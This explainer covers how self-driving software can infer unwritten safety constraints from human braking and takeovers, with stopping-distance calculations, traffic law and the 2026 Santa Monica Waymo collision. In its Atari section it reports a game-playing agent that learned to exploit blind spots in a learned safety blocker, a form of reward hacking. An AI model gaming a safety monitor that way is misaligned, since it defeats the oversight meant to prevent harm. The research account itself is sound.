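# Learning implicit safety constraints from human interventions in autonomous driving

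## The problem: driving that is legal but not careful enough

Learning implicit safety constraints from human interventions is a problem in robotics and machine learning. A human supervisor watches a self-driving car, ready to brake or take the wheel. The supervisor holds the car to safety requirements that nobody wrote into its rules, and the software has to infer them from when the supervisor stops, overrides or corrects the car. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) points out that programming every constraint a robot should obey can be impractical. Many drivers also could not state their own rules if asked.

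Suppose a car is approaching a green light at 50 km/h, the posted limit. A truck parked close to the corner hides the side street from both the car's sensors and the supervisor. Traffic on the side street faces a red light and must give way. Forty metres before the junction, a little under three seconds away at that speed, the supervisor brakes. The side street turns out to be empty. The car has broken none of the rules in its software, although traffic law also contains general duties of care that are much harder to program than a speed limit. The drive produced no accident or near miss to learn from, only one press of the brake pedal before anything had gone wrong. *Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback* (Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein, 2023) comes closest to treating this case directly.

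When the brake was pressed, the car had a map showing the junction and the speed limit, its own position and speed, and the positions of all road users within view of its sensors. Its nominal reward, the objective its engineers gave it at the start, was to reach the destination quickly, with small deductions for rough braking. It also had the traffic rules, programmed as requirements it must never violate. Crossing at 50 km/h was the best plan under this reward and these rules, because every slower crossing would have scored worse and no rule required one, so the car was working as designed.

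The missing requirement was the supervisor's implicit safety constraint. It is presumably something like "slow down where you can't see who might cross", but how much to slow down, and how near the corner, depends on the circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from motorway merging. A driver can accept a small gap between cars in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but needs a larger one in bad weather at high speed, so a rule that set a single gap would be wrong most of the time.

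### Driving as a decision process

Most research on the problem describes driving as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of tasks in which each choice changes the situation for the next one. The model has four main parts. A state describes the situation at one moment, for example that the car is 40 metres from the junction and moving at 50 km/h, the light is green, and a truck stands at the corner. An action is something the car can do in that state, such as holding its speed or braking. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after an action. If the car brakes gently for a second, it will almost certainly travel about a dozen metres and slow to about 40 km/h, but what a pedestrian does in that second is much less certain. The reward is a number for each state and action that is higher when the result better meets the objective. "Markov" means that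 the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the car chooses an action in each state. It may include chance: brake with probability 0.9, hold speed with probability 0.1. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

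where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that searches for such policies by trial and error.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number for each state and action, the cost $c(s,a)$, which is never negative, and a budget $\beta$ for the total. The task becomes

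$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\beta,$$

where $J_c$ adds up costs in the way that $J_r$ adds up rewards. For the car at the junction, the cost might be 1 whenever it passes a hidden side street too fast and 0 otherwise. Running a red light would have a cost function of its own, and the car already has that one. The supervisor's cost function is the unknown. To infer it is to find a $c$ under which the driving that the supervisor accepts is also the best driving available.

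This inference depends heavily on knowing the nominal reward. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, assume that the reward is known because otherwise it is hard to tell whether a person is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward, or doing both. Someone who slows down at the truck might simply enjoy slow driving. If we can assume that the supervisor also wants to arrive soon, a slow crossing is evidence of a constraint. Chou and colleagues base their whole method on this reasoning. When a competent person passes up a way of doing the task that would earn more reward and violates no known constraint, they infer that it must violate an unknown one. Here, the supervisor refused to cross at 50 km/h, even though that was quicker and within the programmed rules.

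### Hard, soft and unwritten

The size of the budget determines whether the constraint is hard or soft. A budget of zero makes it hard. Costs are never negative, so the expected total can be zero only if every possible drive has a total of zero, and one fast crossing of a hidden junction on one possible drive breaks the constraint. A budget of 0.1 per trip makes the constraint soft. Ignoring the discount factor, the car may then cross one such junction too fast on one trip in ten, provided it incurs no cost on the others. Strictly, as Liu and colleagues note, the dividing line is the lowest cost that any course of action can achieve, but researchers commonly set that at zero.

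Gaurav and colleagues illustrate the difference with the instruction to use no more than 3 units of energy. As a hard constraint, this limit applies to every trip, while as a soft constraint it applies to the average, so a trip can use 5 units if enough others use 2. The hard constraint also fits the zero-budget formula if the cost is 1 for any trip above 3 units and 0 for the rest.

They also give a reason for using soft constraints. In an uncertain world, the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero, so a zero budget may leave the car with no permissible policy except to stay parked. How serious this problem is depends on the constraint. Avoiding every collision depends partly on other people, but the car controls its own speed almost completely, so a zero budget is quite reasonable for a constraint like "never pass a hidden side street above a certain speed".

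The word "soft" causes some confusion in this literature. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a constraint that the agent may violate, incurring a penalty each time, while trying to keep the total penalty low. Its opening example is a driver who wonders whether to break the speed limit in an emergency. *DRIVE* (2025), a method for learning driving rules from recorded traffic, applies "soft constraints" to the preferences that human drivers follow implicitly and that engineers find difficult to encode by hand. This usage conflates whether a requirement is written down with how strictly it applies. A written rule can be soft, as the speed limit is for the driver in the emergency, and the supervisor's unwritten demand at the parked truck may well be hard. A learner that treats every unwritten rule as only a preference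 assumes how strict the rule is instead of inferring it from evidence.

### A constraint or just a penalty

A designer could learn a new reward from the supervisor instead of learning constraints. The new reward would penalise fast crossings of hidden junctions. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, is designed for this.

One argument for learning a constraint instead is that a carmaker can add it to the planner it already has. Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, did this with constraints learned from NGSIM, a set of recorded American traffic. They treated everything in the planning problem as known except the constraints, and a planner that used the learned constraints had collisions and off-road manoeuvres in less than 1% of cases. A constraint is also easier to inspect. An engineer can read "no more than 30 km/h when less than 10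 metres of the side street is visible" and disagree with it, which is difficult with a reward whose parts all trade off against one another. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a simple reward plus a few hard constraints is often the shorter description of what people do.

Learned constraints can also be reused when the task changes. Chou and colleagues give the example of an accident scene, which a car must avoid whatever its task. The traffic can change too, and *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) tests this at a simulated intersection. The software learns constraints on speed, distance, collisions and leaving the road among defensive drivers, who keep large gaps, and then has to apply them among aggressive ones.

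Many researchers think a penalty can achieve the same result as a constraint. The general form of this view is the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, traces it to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Applied to constraints, this means subtracting $\lambda c$ from the reward and making the multiplier $\lambda$ large enough. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state, penalises drives that exceed the budget, and proves that every optimal policy satisfies the constraint when $\lambda$ is above a certain value.

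Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth apply the argument to constraint inference in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The standard method nests three optimisations, over cost functions, the multiplier and policies. They prove that optimising the multiplier is unnecessary when the set of candidate cost functions is closed under scaling, meaning that if it contains $c$, it also contains $2c$ and $10c$. The learner can then absorb the multiplier into the cost and run ordinary reward inference. This simpler procedure performed as well as or better than the older methods on a collection of simulated control tasks.

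The case for penalties is good while the car stays in the environment where it learned, but weaker elsewhere. Liu and colleagues show this with a route problem. The shortest route earns a reward of 10 and passes through a certain place, the next shortest earns 9 and avoids it, and the expert always takes the second. A learner can explain this choice either by treating the place as off limits or by giving it a penalty slightly greater than 1, say 1.5. If the second route earned only 8, a car following the off-limits rule would still take it. A car using the penalty would value the shortest route at 8.5 and drive through the place.

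The same thing could happen at the green light. Suppose slowing down adds three seconds to the trip, and the software accounts for the supervisor's braking with a penalty for speeding past the truck, equal to four seconds of delay. On another day the light is about to change, and a car that slows will wait through forty seconds of red. The penalty is too small to outweigh that delay, so the car speeds past the truck.

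The supervisor's behaviour shows only that the penalty exceeds three seconds; it sets no upper limit. A designer who raises the figure to a million, so that the car will never trade the requirement away, is relying on something other than the data and has in effect adopted a hard constraint. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off theoretically. A learned correction to the reward needs less data than a learned constraint, but it may fail to keep the car safe in a new environment. According to Yue and colleagues, a hard constraint keeps its guarantee after such a move. A soft constraint can lose it if the new environment responds differently to the same actions, and a reward correction is vulnerable both to that and to changes in the reward. However, if the software infers the wrong constraint,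 the car will carry that mistake into new environments too.

Even in an unchanged environment, a penalty and a constraint can lead to different behaviour if the constraint allows some of the penalised behaviour. Suppose a fast crossing saves three seconds, and the car may make at most one in ten of its crossings fast. If the penalty for a fast crossing is below three seconds, the car always crosses fast, and if it is above three, the car never does. At exactly three, every mix of fast and slow crossings scores the same, so no penalty ensures that the car crosses fast one time in ten. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a two-state example of the same effect. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows it in a patrol task, where a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions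 and no fixed weighting of rewards ensures that it learns to.

This objection to penalties matters less for cars than it may seem to, because it is an argument for a policy that chooses actions at random at hidden junctions. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concedes that randomised behaviour is hard to account for in applications such as autonomous driving.

A more practical difficulty is that a penalty doesn't specify the level the car has to meet. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into two classes, under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%. They tried twenty penalty sizes spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The fourteen smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the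 multiplier during training until the constraint holds hit the target for fifteen of twenty settings on the same grid. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a penalty that worked. Their larger worry is accountability. Raising a stated limit from 30 to 40 km/h is a visible decision that someone has to defend, whereas lowering a penalty weight passes for routine tuning. They advise deciding first whether something is a preference or a requirement, and using penalties only for preferences. By that rule, a penalty would suit comfort in the back seat but not the need to avoid hitting a cyclist behind a truck.

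### What the supervisor provides

People can show a car how they want it to drive in several ways, some more informative than others. In a full demonstration, a human drives the whole trip and the software learns from the recording. The recording shows good driving, but a careful driver seldom gets into the situations that a less careful machine would. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues count this mismatch among the main drawbacks of demonstrations.

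A stop is the least informative kind of intervention. When the human halts the car, the software learns where that happened and what the car was doing, but not what the human would have done instead. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023) studies a learner in this position, which can observe its reward but must infer the constraints from the stops alone.

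In a takeover, the human drives for a while before handing back control. If the supervisor at the junction had slowed to 25 km/h, driven past the truck and then handed back control, the recording would contain an acceptable speed as well as an unacceptable one. In a directional correction, the car keeps driving while the human taps the brake or presses lightly on the wheel. This shows the direction of the change needed, such as slower or further left, but not the amount.

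The human gives no reason in any of the four cases. The supervisor who braked 40 metres from the junction may have been reacting to the hidden side street, to the chance that the truck's driver would open a door, or to a light that had been green for a long time. Each explanation leads to a different constraint, so the software must first work out what the human was reacting to. It must then predict whether the human would also brake at 40 km/h, or at 50 km/h with half of the side street in view. It must also determine where else the constraint applies, because the next obstruction may be a hedge beside a pedestrian crossing with no traffic light.

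## The safe speed at a blocked view, and what the law says about it

Braking 40 metres before an empty side street can look like nerves, but there is a good physical reason for it. A car that has to stop first travels some distance while the driver or the software reacts, and then some more while the brakes work. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and braking at a constant rate $a$, the total is

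$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a reaction time of 1 second and firm braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs about 30 metres to stop. It covers 14 metres before the brakes act and 16 metres afterwards.

Now suppose that the truck at the corner hides the side street so well that someone crossing comes into view only when the car is 15 metres from their path. The highest speed from which the car can still stop is

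$$v_{\max}=a\left(\sqrt{t^2+\frac{2d}{a}}-t\right),$$

which comes to 8.7 metres per second, or about 31 km/h. A car doing 50 km/h would use up 14 of the 15 metres before its brakes acted, and would hit the person at about 48 km/h. At 40 km/h the impact speed would be about 32 km/h.

By the same figures, the car must be down to 31 km/h by the time it is 15 metres away, which is why the supervisor braked so early. If the car starts slowing at 40 metres, it has 25 metres to reach that speed and can brake at a moderate 2.3 m/s². If it waits until 20 metres, it has only 5 metres and would have to brake at nearly 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. To be able to stop, a driver has to brake before knowing whether anyone is there, so the empty side street is no evidence that the supervisor was wrong.

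A computer may react faster than a person. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the safe speed rises to 42 km/h. But even a car that reacted instantly would need 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h. On a wet road, where the brakes might slow the car at only 4 m/s², the safe speed with a one-second reaction time falls to 28 km/h.

### What the green light changes

A green light gives the car priority, but drivers still run red lights, cyclists roll through them, and pedestrians cross when they think they see a gap. The truck also hides the car from these people. The signal makes it less likely that someone will cross the car's path, probably by a lot for other cars and by much less for people on foot.

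The stopping-distance formula contains no probabilities. It gives the speed from which the car can stop if someone appears, while the green light is a reason to think that nobody will. To decide whether to slow down, the supervisor has to weigh the two. Slowing to 31 km/h and speeding up again costs roughly a second and a half. Let $p$ be the chance that someone crosses at the wrong moment, and let $H$ be the harm of hitting them, measured in seconds of delay that would be equally bad. If slowing down prevents the harm entirely, it is worthwhile when

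$$pH>1.5.$$

Someone who thinks a serious collision is as bad as 1,000 hours of delay should therefore slow down if the chance is above about one in 2.4 million. If they think it is as bad as 10,000 hours, the threshold falls to about one in 24 million. An intermediate speed can also make sense because a slower impact does less harm, and a driver who trusts the signal might reasonably choose 40 km/h.

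Two supervisors who agree about the value of a life can thus brake at different speeds because they disagree about how often people run red lights. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) uses a pedestrian crossing with limited visibility as an example of this kind of trade-off, between the safety of people who may be there and the flow of traffic. It points out that human drivers settle the trade-off intuitively, case by case, whereas an automated vehicle needs a systematic answer that applies to every vehicle running the software. A large fleet may quickly pass a million hidden corners, so a one-in-a-million chance that matters little to one driver on one trip matters more for the fleet.

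### The general duty of care

Crossing at 50 km/h may not have been legal. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law from which American states take the principles and much of the wording of their traffic codes, forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions, including actual and potential hazards". *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) counts this among the code's three basic responsibilities, along with staying in lane and keeping a reasonable following distance. A cyclist who may be behind a truck is a potential hazard in the ordinary sense, so a driver can break this rule without exceeding the posted limit.

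Section 1180 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law requires drivers to reduce their speed appropriately when they approach and cross an intersection. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to be able to stop within the stretch of road they can see, which is close to the formula above. However, that rule concerns the driver's own road and gives no figure for someone who might come out from the side.

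The Uniform Vehicle Code also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians. This duty applies regardless of the code's other provisions, so a green light does not excuse a driver for ignoring someone in the road. Under California's standard jury instruction, which D'Amato and colleagues also quote, drivers must keep a lookout for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles and must control their speed.

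A court might not have sided with the supervisor. D'Amato and colleagues define the car's duty of care on the expectation that other people act reasonably, and running a red light is unreasonable. By that definition, a car crossing at 50 km/h may well have met its duty to drivers on the side street, though its duty to a pedestrian is less clear. Where the law leaves room for judgement, they advise designers to choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, provided it poses no unreasonable risk. A cautious supervisor may well hold the car to a stricter standard.

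### Why knowing the law is not enough

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a program can check it by comparing two numbers. "Reasonable and prudent" is a standard, so somebody has to decide what it requires for a particular truck, corner and light. Software that contains every rule in the traffic code can still lack this standard, which is the part of the law that matters most at a hidden junction. A modern language model could reproduce the clause and even suggest a sensible speed, but the clause contains no number to check the suggestion against.

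The developers have to supply the number. D'Amato and colleagues give the example of following distance, where developers must turn a "reasonable and prudent" gap into a figure that the car can maintain. They argue that the test of reasonableness for human drivers should also apply to such programming decisions.

Court rulings sometimes clarify what a traffic law allows. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court explained that drivers may leave their lane to some degree, when prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed out of a bike lane. A developer can use that ruling almost directly. But D'Amato and colleagues note that most violations go unnoticed, few of the rest lead to a trial, and fewer still reach an appeals court, whose ruling applies only in its own state. A developer is therefore unlikely to find a ruling on a case involving a green light, a parked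 truck and a car travelling at 50 km/h.

A court ruling is in effect an example of conduct that was or was not acceptable in particular circumstances. The supervisor's braking provides the same kind of example. These interventions have much less authority than rulings and come without reasons, but a test fleet can collect thousands of them without anyone having to get hurt first.

Regulators have made some progress in turning the standard into numbers. Suryana and colleagues describe guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe that model a "competent and careful" driver, whom regulators can compare with an automated one. The models use measures such as the time gap to the vehicle ahead, and cover situations such as another car cutting in or the car in front braking, where everyone gains if the automated vehicle responds well. A hidden crossing is harder because slowing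 down nearly always delays other people when nobody is there.

A clear rule doesn't guarantee good driving either. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Video usually shows whether a car drove past a stopped school bus, so people argue about why the software failed and how to fix it. At a hidden junction, people can watch the same video and disagree about whether anything went wrong.

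### The Santa Monica collision

A collision in Santa Monica, California, produced that sort of disagreement. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. The most detailed official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went towards the front of it, and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). The girl had minor injuries.

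Waymo defended the car in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). It said the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, slowing the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph at contact. Waymo's model of a fully attentive human driver in the same situation gave a contact speed of about 14 mph, and the company presented the difference as a safety benefit of its technology.

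Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that the model measures how well a driver reacts once the child is visible, but not whether the driver should already have been more cautious outside a school at drop-off time, when a child stepping out between vehicles is an ordinary event. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

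The published speeds allow a rough check of how much caution was worth. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. A car that slows from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance could therefore have stopped completely in that distance from

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 16\text{ mph}.$$

The human in Waymo's model hits the girl at 14 mph because they start braking later than the car. By the same reasoning, a human who braked as hard as the car would have stopped in time from about 12 mph. Driving 5 mph slower would have helped the human more than reacting as fast as the computer. These figures are rough, because the speeds are rounded and a slower car would have reached the spot at a different moment. But they support Koopman's view that the speed chosen beforehand matters at least as much as the reaction.

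They don't show that a careful human would have been driving at 12 mph. Koopman concedes that outsiders don't know whether the car had already adapted to its surroundings. The car was going 8 mph below the posted limit, but that may have been deliberate caution or it may have still been picking up speed after turning left. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the girl was doing before she appeared.

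The posted limit was a poor guide to the danger. FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica* reported that a local ordinance limits drivers to 15 mph in school zones when children are present, which raised the question of why the car was doing 17. The NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of the 15 mph zone, a distance a car covers in about 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The limit rose by 10 mph at the boundary, but the queue of cars and the children getting out of them continued beyond it.

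NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January. Its notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It also covers the car's intended behaviour around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted limits. The agency later asked Waymo how its cars detect children and groups of children, but the public version of Waymo's reply omits the answers. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome, and the NTSB's preliminary report does not determine the cause.

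According to NHTSA, the car had no safety operator in it. A supervisor at the wheel might have slowed down on seeing the queue, before the girl was visible. That would have given the developers some evidence of how much caution a person thinks the scene calls for, whereas here their evidence came from a collision.

### Writing the requirement by hand

Engineers can write the missing requirement themselves, most directly with an occlusion-aware planner. This software imagines a road user just beyond what the sensors can see, assumes a speed and direction for them, and accepts only plans that would let the car avoid them. It needs no accident data or supervisor, and it works whether a hedge or a truck blocks the view. If real people stay within the assumed behaviour, and the sensors and brakes work as expected, the car won't hit them.

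The difficulty is in choosing the assumption. In the calculation at the start of this section, someone came into view when the car was 15 metres away, but a pedestrian could also step out when it is closer. Suppose that they need time $\tau$ to get from the edge of the truck to the car's path. If the car is very close, it passes before they arrive. The worst case is a car just too far away to get past first, at a distance of about $v\tau$. It can stop in that distance only if

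$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le v\tau,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\le 2a(\tau-t).$$

Suppose the truck's edge is 1.5 metres from the car's path, and the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second reaches the car's path after 1 second, so the car may drive at up to 30 km/h. A child running at 3 metres per second reaches it after half a second, which lowers the limit to about 9 km/h. For a human driver with a one-second reaction time, no speed is low enough in either case.

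A planner that always allowed for the running child would therefore crawl along every street lined with parked cars, taking almost three minutes to cover 400 metres, compared with half a minute at 50 km/h. People don't drive that slowly, and drivers behind would not expect it at a green light. Engineers can relax the assumption by supposing that children rarely run out, or that hidden cars stop at red lights, but each change is a judgement about acceptable risk.

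Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by the Israeli company Mobileye, tries to settle such judgements by defining what each road user is responsible for. It is a set of rules which, if everyone followed them, would prevent all collisions. The best-known part is a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead. For a car at speed $v$ behind another at speed $v_f$, it is

$$d_{\min}=vt+\tfrac12 a_+t^2+\frac{(v+a_+t)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

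This assumes that the rear car accelerates at $a_+$ throughout its reaction time $t$ and then brakes at only $b$, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_f$. If $t$ is 1 second, $a_+$ is 2 m/s², $b$ is 4 m/s² and $b_f$ is 8 m/s², two cars travelling at 50 km/h have to stay 34 metres apart, or about two and a half seconds.

RSS also has a rule about limited visibility. The car may assume that a hidden road user behaves within reasonable bounds, for example by staying below some maximum speed, but it must drive so that it can respond properly when one appears. It doesn't have to plan for the most extreme cases, because anyone who exceeds the bounds is responsible for what follows. At the parked truck, though, the rule may not require what the supervisor wanted. Cross traffic has to give way at the red light, so a driver who ran it would be at fault, and the car would have to brake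 only once it could see the violation. That is a defensible way to assign blame, but the supervisor presumably wanted to avoid the crash whoever was at fault.

D'Amato and colleagues, by contrast, consider RSS's following distance much greater than the legal duty of care requires, because it is meant to guarantee that no collision happens. An excessive margin slows traffic and can remove options in an emergency. A car that must keep a very large distance from everyone may be unable to swerve around a pedestrian, because the swerve would bring it too close to someone else.

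Rulebooks, an approach that D'Amato and colleagues associate with the company Motional, handle conflicts between requirements by ranking them. Engineers write each requirement as a function that measures how badly a planned path violates it, and the planner gives up a lower-ranked requirement before a higher one. The Uniform Vehicle Code already contains a simple ranking of this sort, since it generally prohibits stopping in an intersection but allows it when necessary to avoid a conflict with other traffic.

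A ranking shows what the designers think matters most, and a regulator can object to it. But it doesn't determine how fast the car should pass the truck. If "avoid collisions" comes first and covers only road users whom the car can see, it has no effect at the junction until somebody appears. If it covers everyone who might be there and comes above making progress, then any delay is justified if it removes even the smallest risk, and the car may have to creep past. Ranking the requirements doesn't set how much risk of hitting someone hidden from view is tolerable, so the engineers need a further requirement that does.

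All these methods let people examine the requirement before the car drives anywhere, and the requirement also covers dangerous situations that no supervisor has yet met. Learning from interventions is better where the right figure depends on circumstances that nobody thought to list, such as a school at drop-off time. Engineers could also combine the two by keeping the stopping-distance formula and using interventions to estimate what to assume about hidden people. If supervisors regularly let the car pass blocked corners at 35 km/h when it has a green light but brake at 45 km/h, the assumption that fits their behaviour lies somewhere between expecting a running child and expecting an empty street.

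## What a human intervention says about danger

Before software can use a press of the brake pedal as evidence, it needs an assumption about when the supervisor presses it. If supervisors brake only once the car is in trouble, then something must have been wrong 40 metres before the junction, where the road was empty. If they brake as soon as they expect trouble, the problem may have been three seconds ahead, behind the truck. A supervisor model expresses an assumption of this kind as the probability of an intervention in each situation, given the constraint $c$ that the supervisor has in mind. The software can then reason backwards with Bayes' rule,

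$$P(c\mid\text{interventions})\propto P(\text{interventions}\mid c)\,P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the plausibility of the constraint beforehand. A constraint gains probability if it would have made the supervisor likely to act as they did. If the supervisor model is wrong, more interventions can make the software surer of the wrong constraint.

### Taking the intervention literally

The simplest model treats any action the supervisor stopped as forbidden in that state and every other action as allowed. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used this model to train programs to play Atari games without ever causing a catastrophe, even early in training, when a program acts almost at random. A human watched a slowed-down game and saw each move before it took effect. If the move was catastrophic, the human replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty. After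 about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and it then supervised the game at full speed. Because missing a catastrophe was worse than blocking a harmless move, they set the Blocker to stop a move even when it estimated a fairly low probability that the human would have blocked it.

The researchers decided what counted as a catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Unsupervised programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while supervised ones caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on programs it had not previously supervised, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden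 area near the bottom of the screen.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues gave some programs the penalty without blocking the move. These programs never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the programs forgot what they had learned. Once a program avoided the bottom of the screen, it no longer received the penalties that had taught it to do so. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

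The method worked less well in Road Runner. The program could score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated the first level, which yielded more points than the second. This gave it an incentive to find deaths that the Blocker would miss. After 16 million frames, it learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed the danger because that part of the screen looks different from the rest, and the death rate rose almost to its unsupervised level. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an unsupervised program. A car rewarded for quick trips has a similar incentive to find gaps in a learned constraint.

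The method also needs a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one moment of play, $\rho$ is the number of moments they must watch for each catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But a program that had already learned to stay out of trouble would raise $\rho$ to about 100,000, and the same lesson would take 110 days. A car that is fit for public roads is more like this second program, since almost everything it does is acceptable.

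A player could avoid all three catastrophes at the last moment, so the human needed no foresight. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues note that driving has dangers of both kinds. The stopping distances show that a driver has to respond early to the hidden side street, and labels taken literally handle this badly. They forbid holding 50 km/h at 40 metres from the junction, which was harmless in itself, but allow it at 41 metres, since the supervisor let that pass. They don't cover driving past the truck at 50 km/h, because the supervisor never let the car get that far. A planner designed to arrive quickly could slow slightly at 40 metres and then speed up again without violating any label. In practice, a classifier would extend the label to similar states, but it would need some other basis for deciding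 which states are similar.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses how much such labels leave undetermined. In one of its simulations, a supervisor stops a lunar lander whenever it descends too quickly near the ground. Software that learns only to avoid being stopped can succeed by never going near the ground. If a supervisor stopped every action except the best one, only one policy would avoid all interventions. If the supervisor objected to just one action in one state, a vast number of policies would avoid them, many of them useless. The paper measures this ambiguity by the largest difference in true reward between two policies that both keep interventions to a minimum. Its method chooses among such policies by staying close to what the software did before.

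An action the supervisor never stopped may still be worth avoiding if it makes a later intervention inevitable. A planner can therefore apply the label from an intervention at 40 metres to earlier states, at 41 or 45 metres. At the junction, this extends the label in the wrong direction, because the supervisor was concerned about something further along the road.

### A boundary in the supervisor's mind

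*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) assumes instead that supervisors imagine what could happen next and step in when the robot leaves the set of states they believe to be safe.

The idea comes from reachability analysis, a way of calculating which states can lead to which others. It starts with the states the robot must never enter, such as contact with an obstacle, and then finds every state from which the robot might be unable to avoid them. The remaining states form the safe set, from which the robot can still avoid harm if it acts well from then on. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a vehicle between two walls, which has to go slower the closer it gets to either one.

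Some of what happens is outside the robot's control, so the calculation treats the problem as a game. The robot does its best to stay away from the obstacle, while a disturbance, such as wind or another road user, pushes it towards the obstacle as hard as its assumed limits allow. The value function $V$ gives the closest that the robot would come if both sides played perfectly, and a negative value means a collision. For a car at speed $v$ that is $x$ metres from a fixed obstacle and can brake at $a$, with no disturbance, it is simply the gap left once the car has stopped:

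$$V=x-\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s² leaves the safe set 16 metres from the obstacle. A supervisor who thinks the brakes are half as strong will expect it to leave at 32 metres. They may also want a margin $\mu$ and step in when $V$ falls to, say, 10 metres rather than zero. McPherson and colleagues allow for both possibilities but assume supervisors err only on the side of caution.

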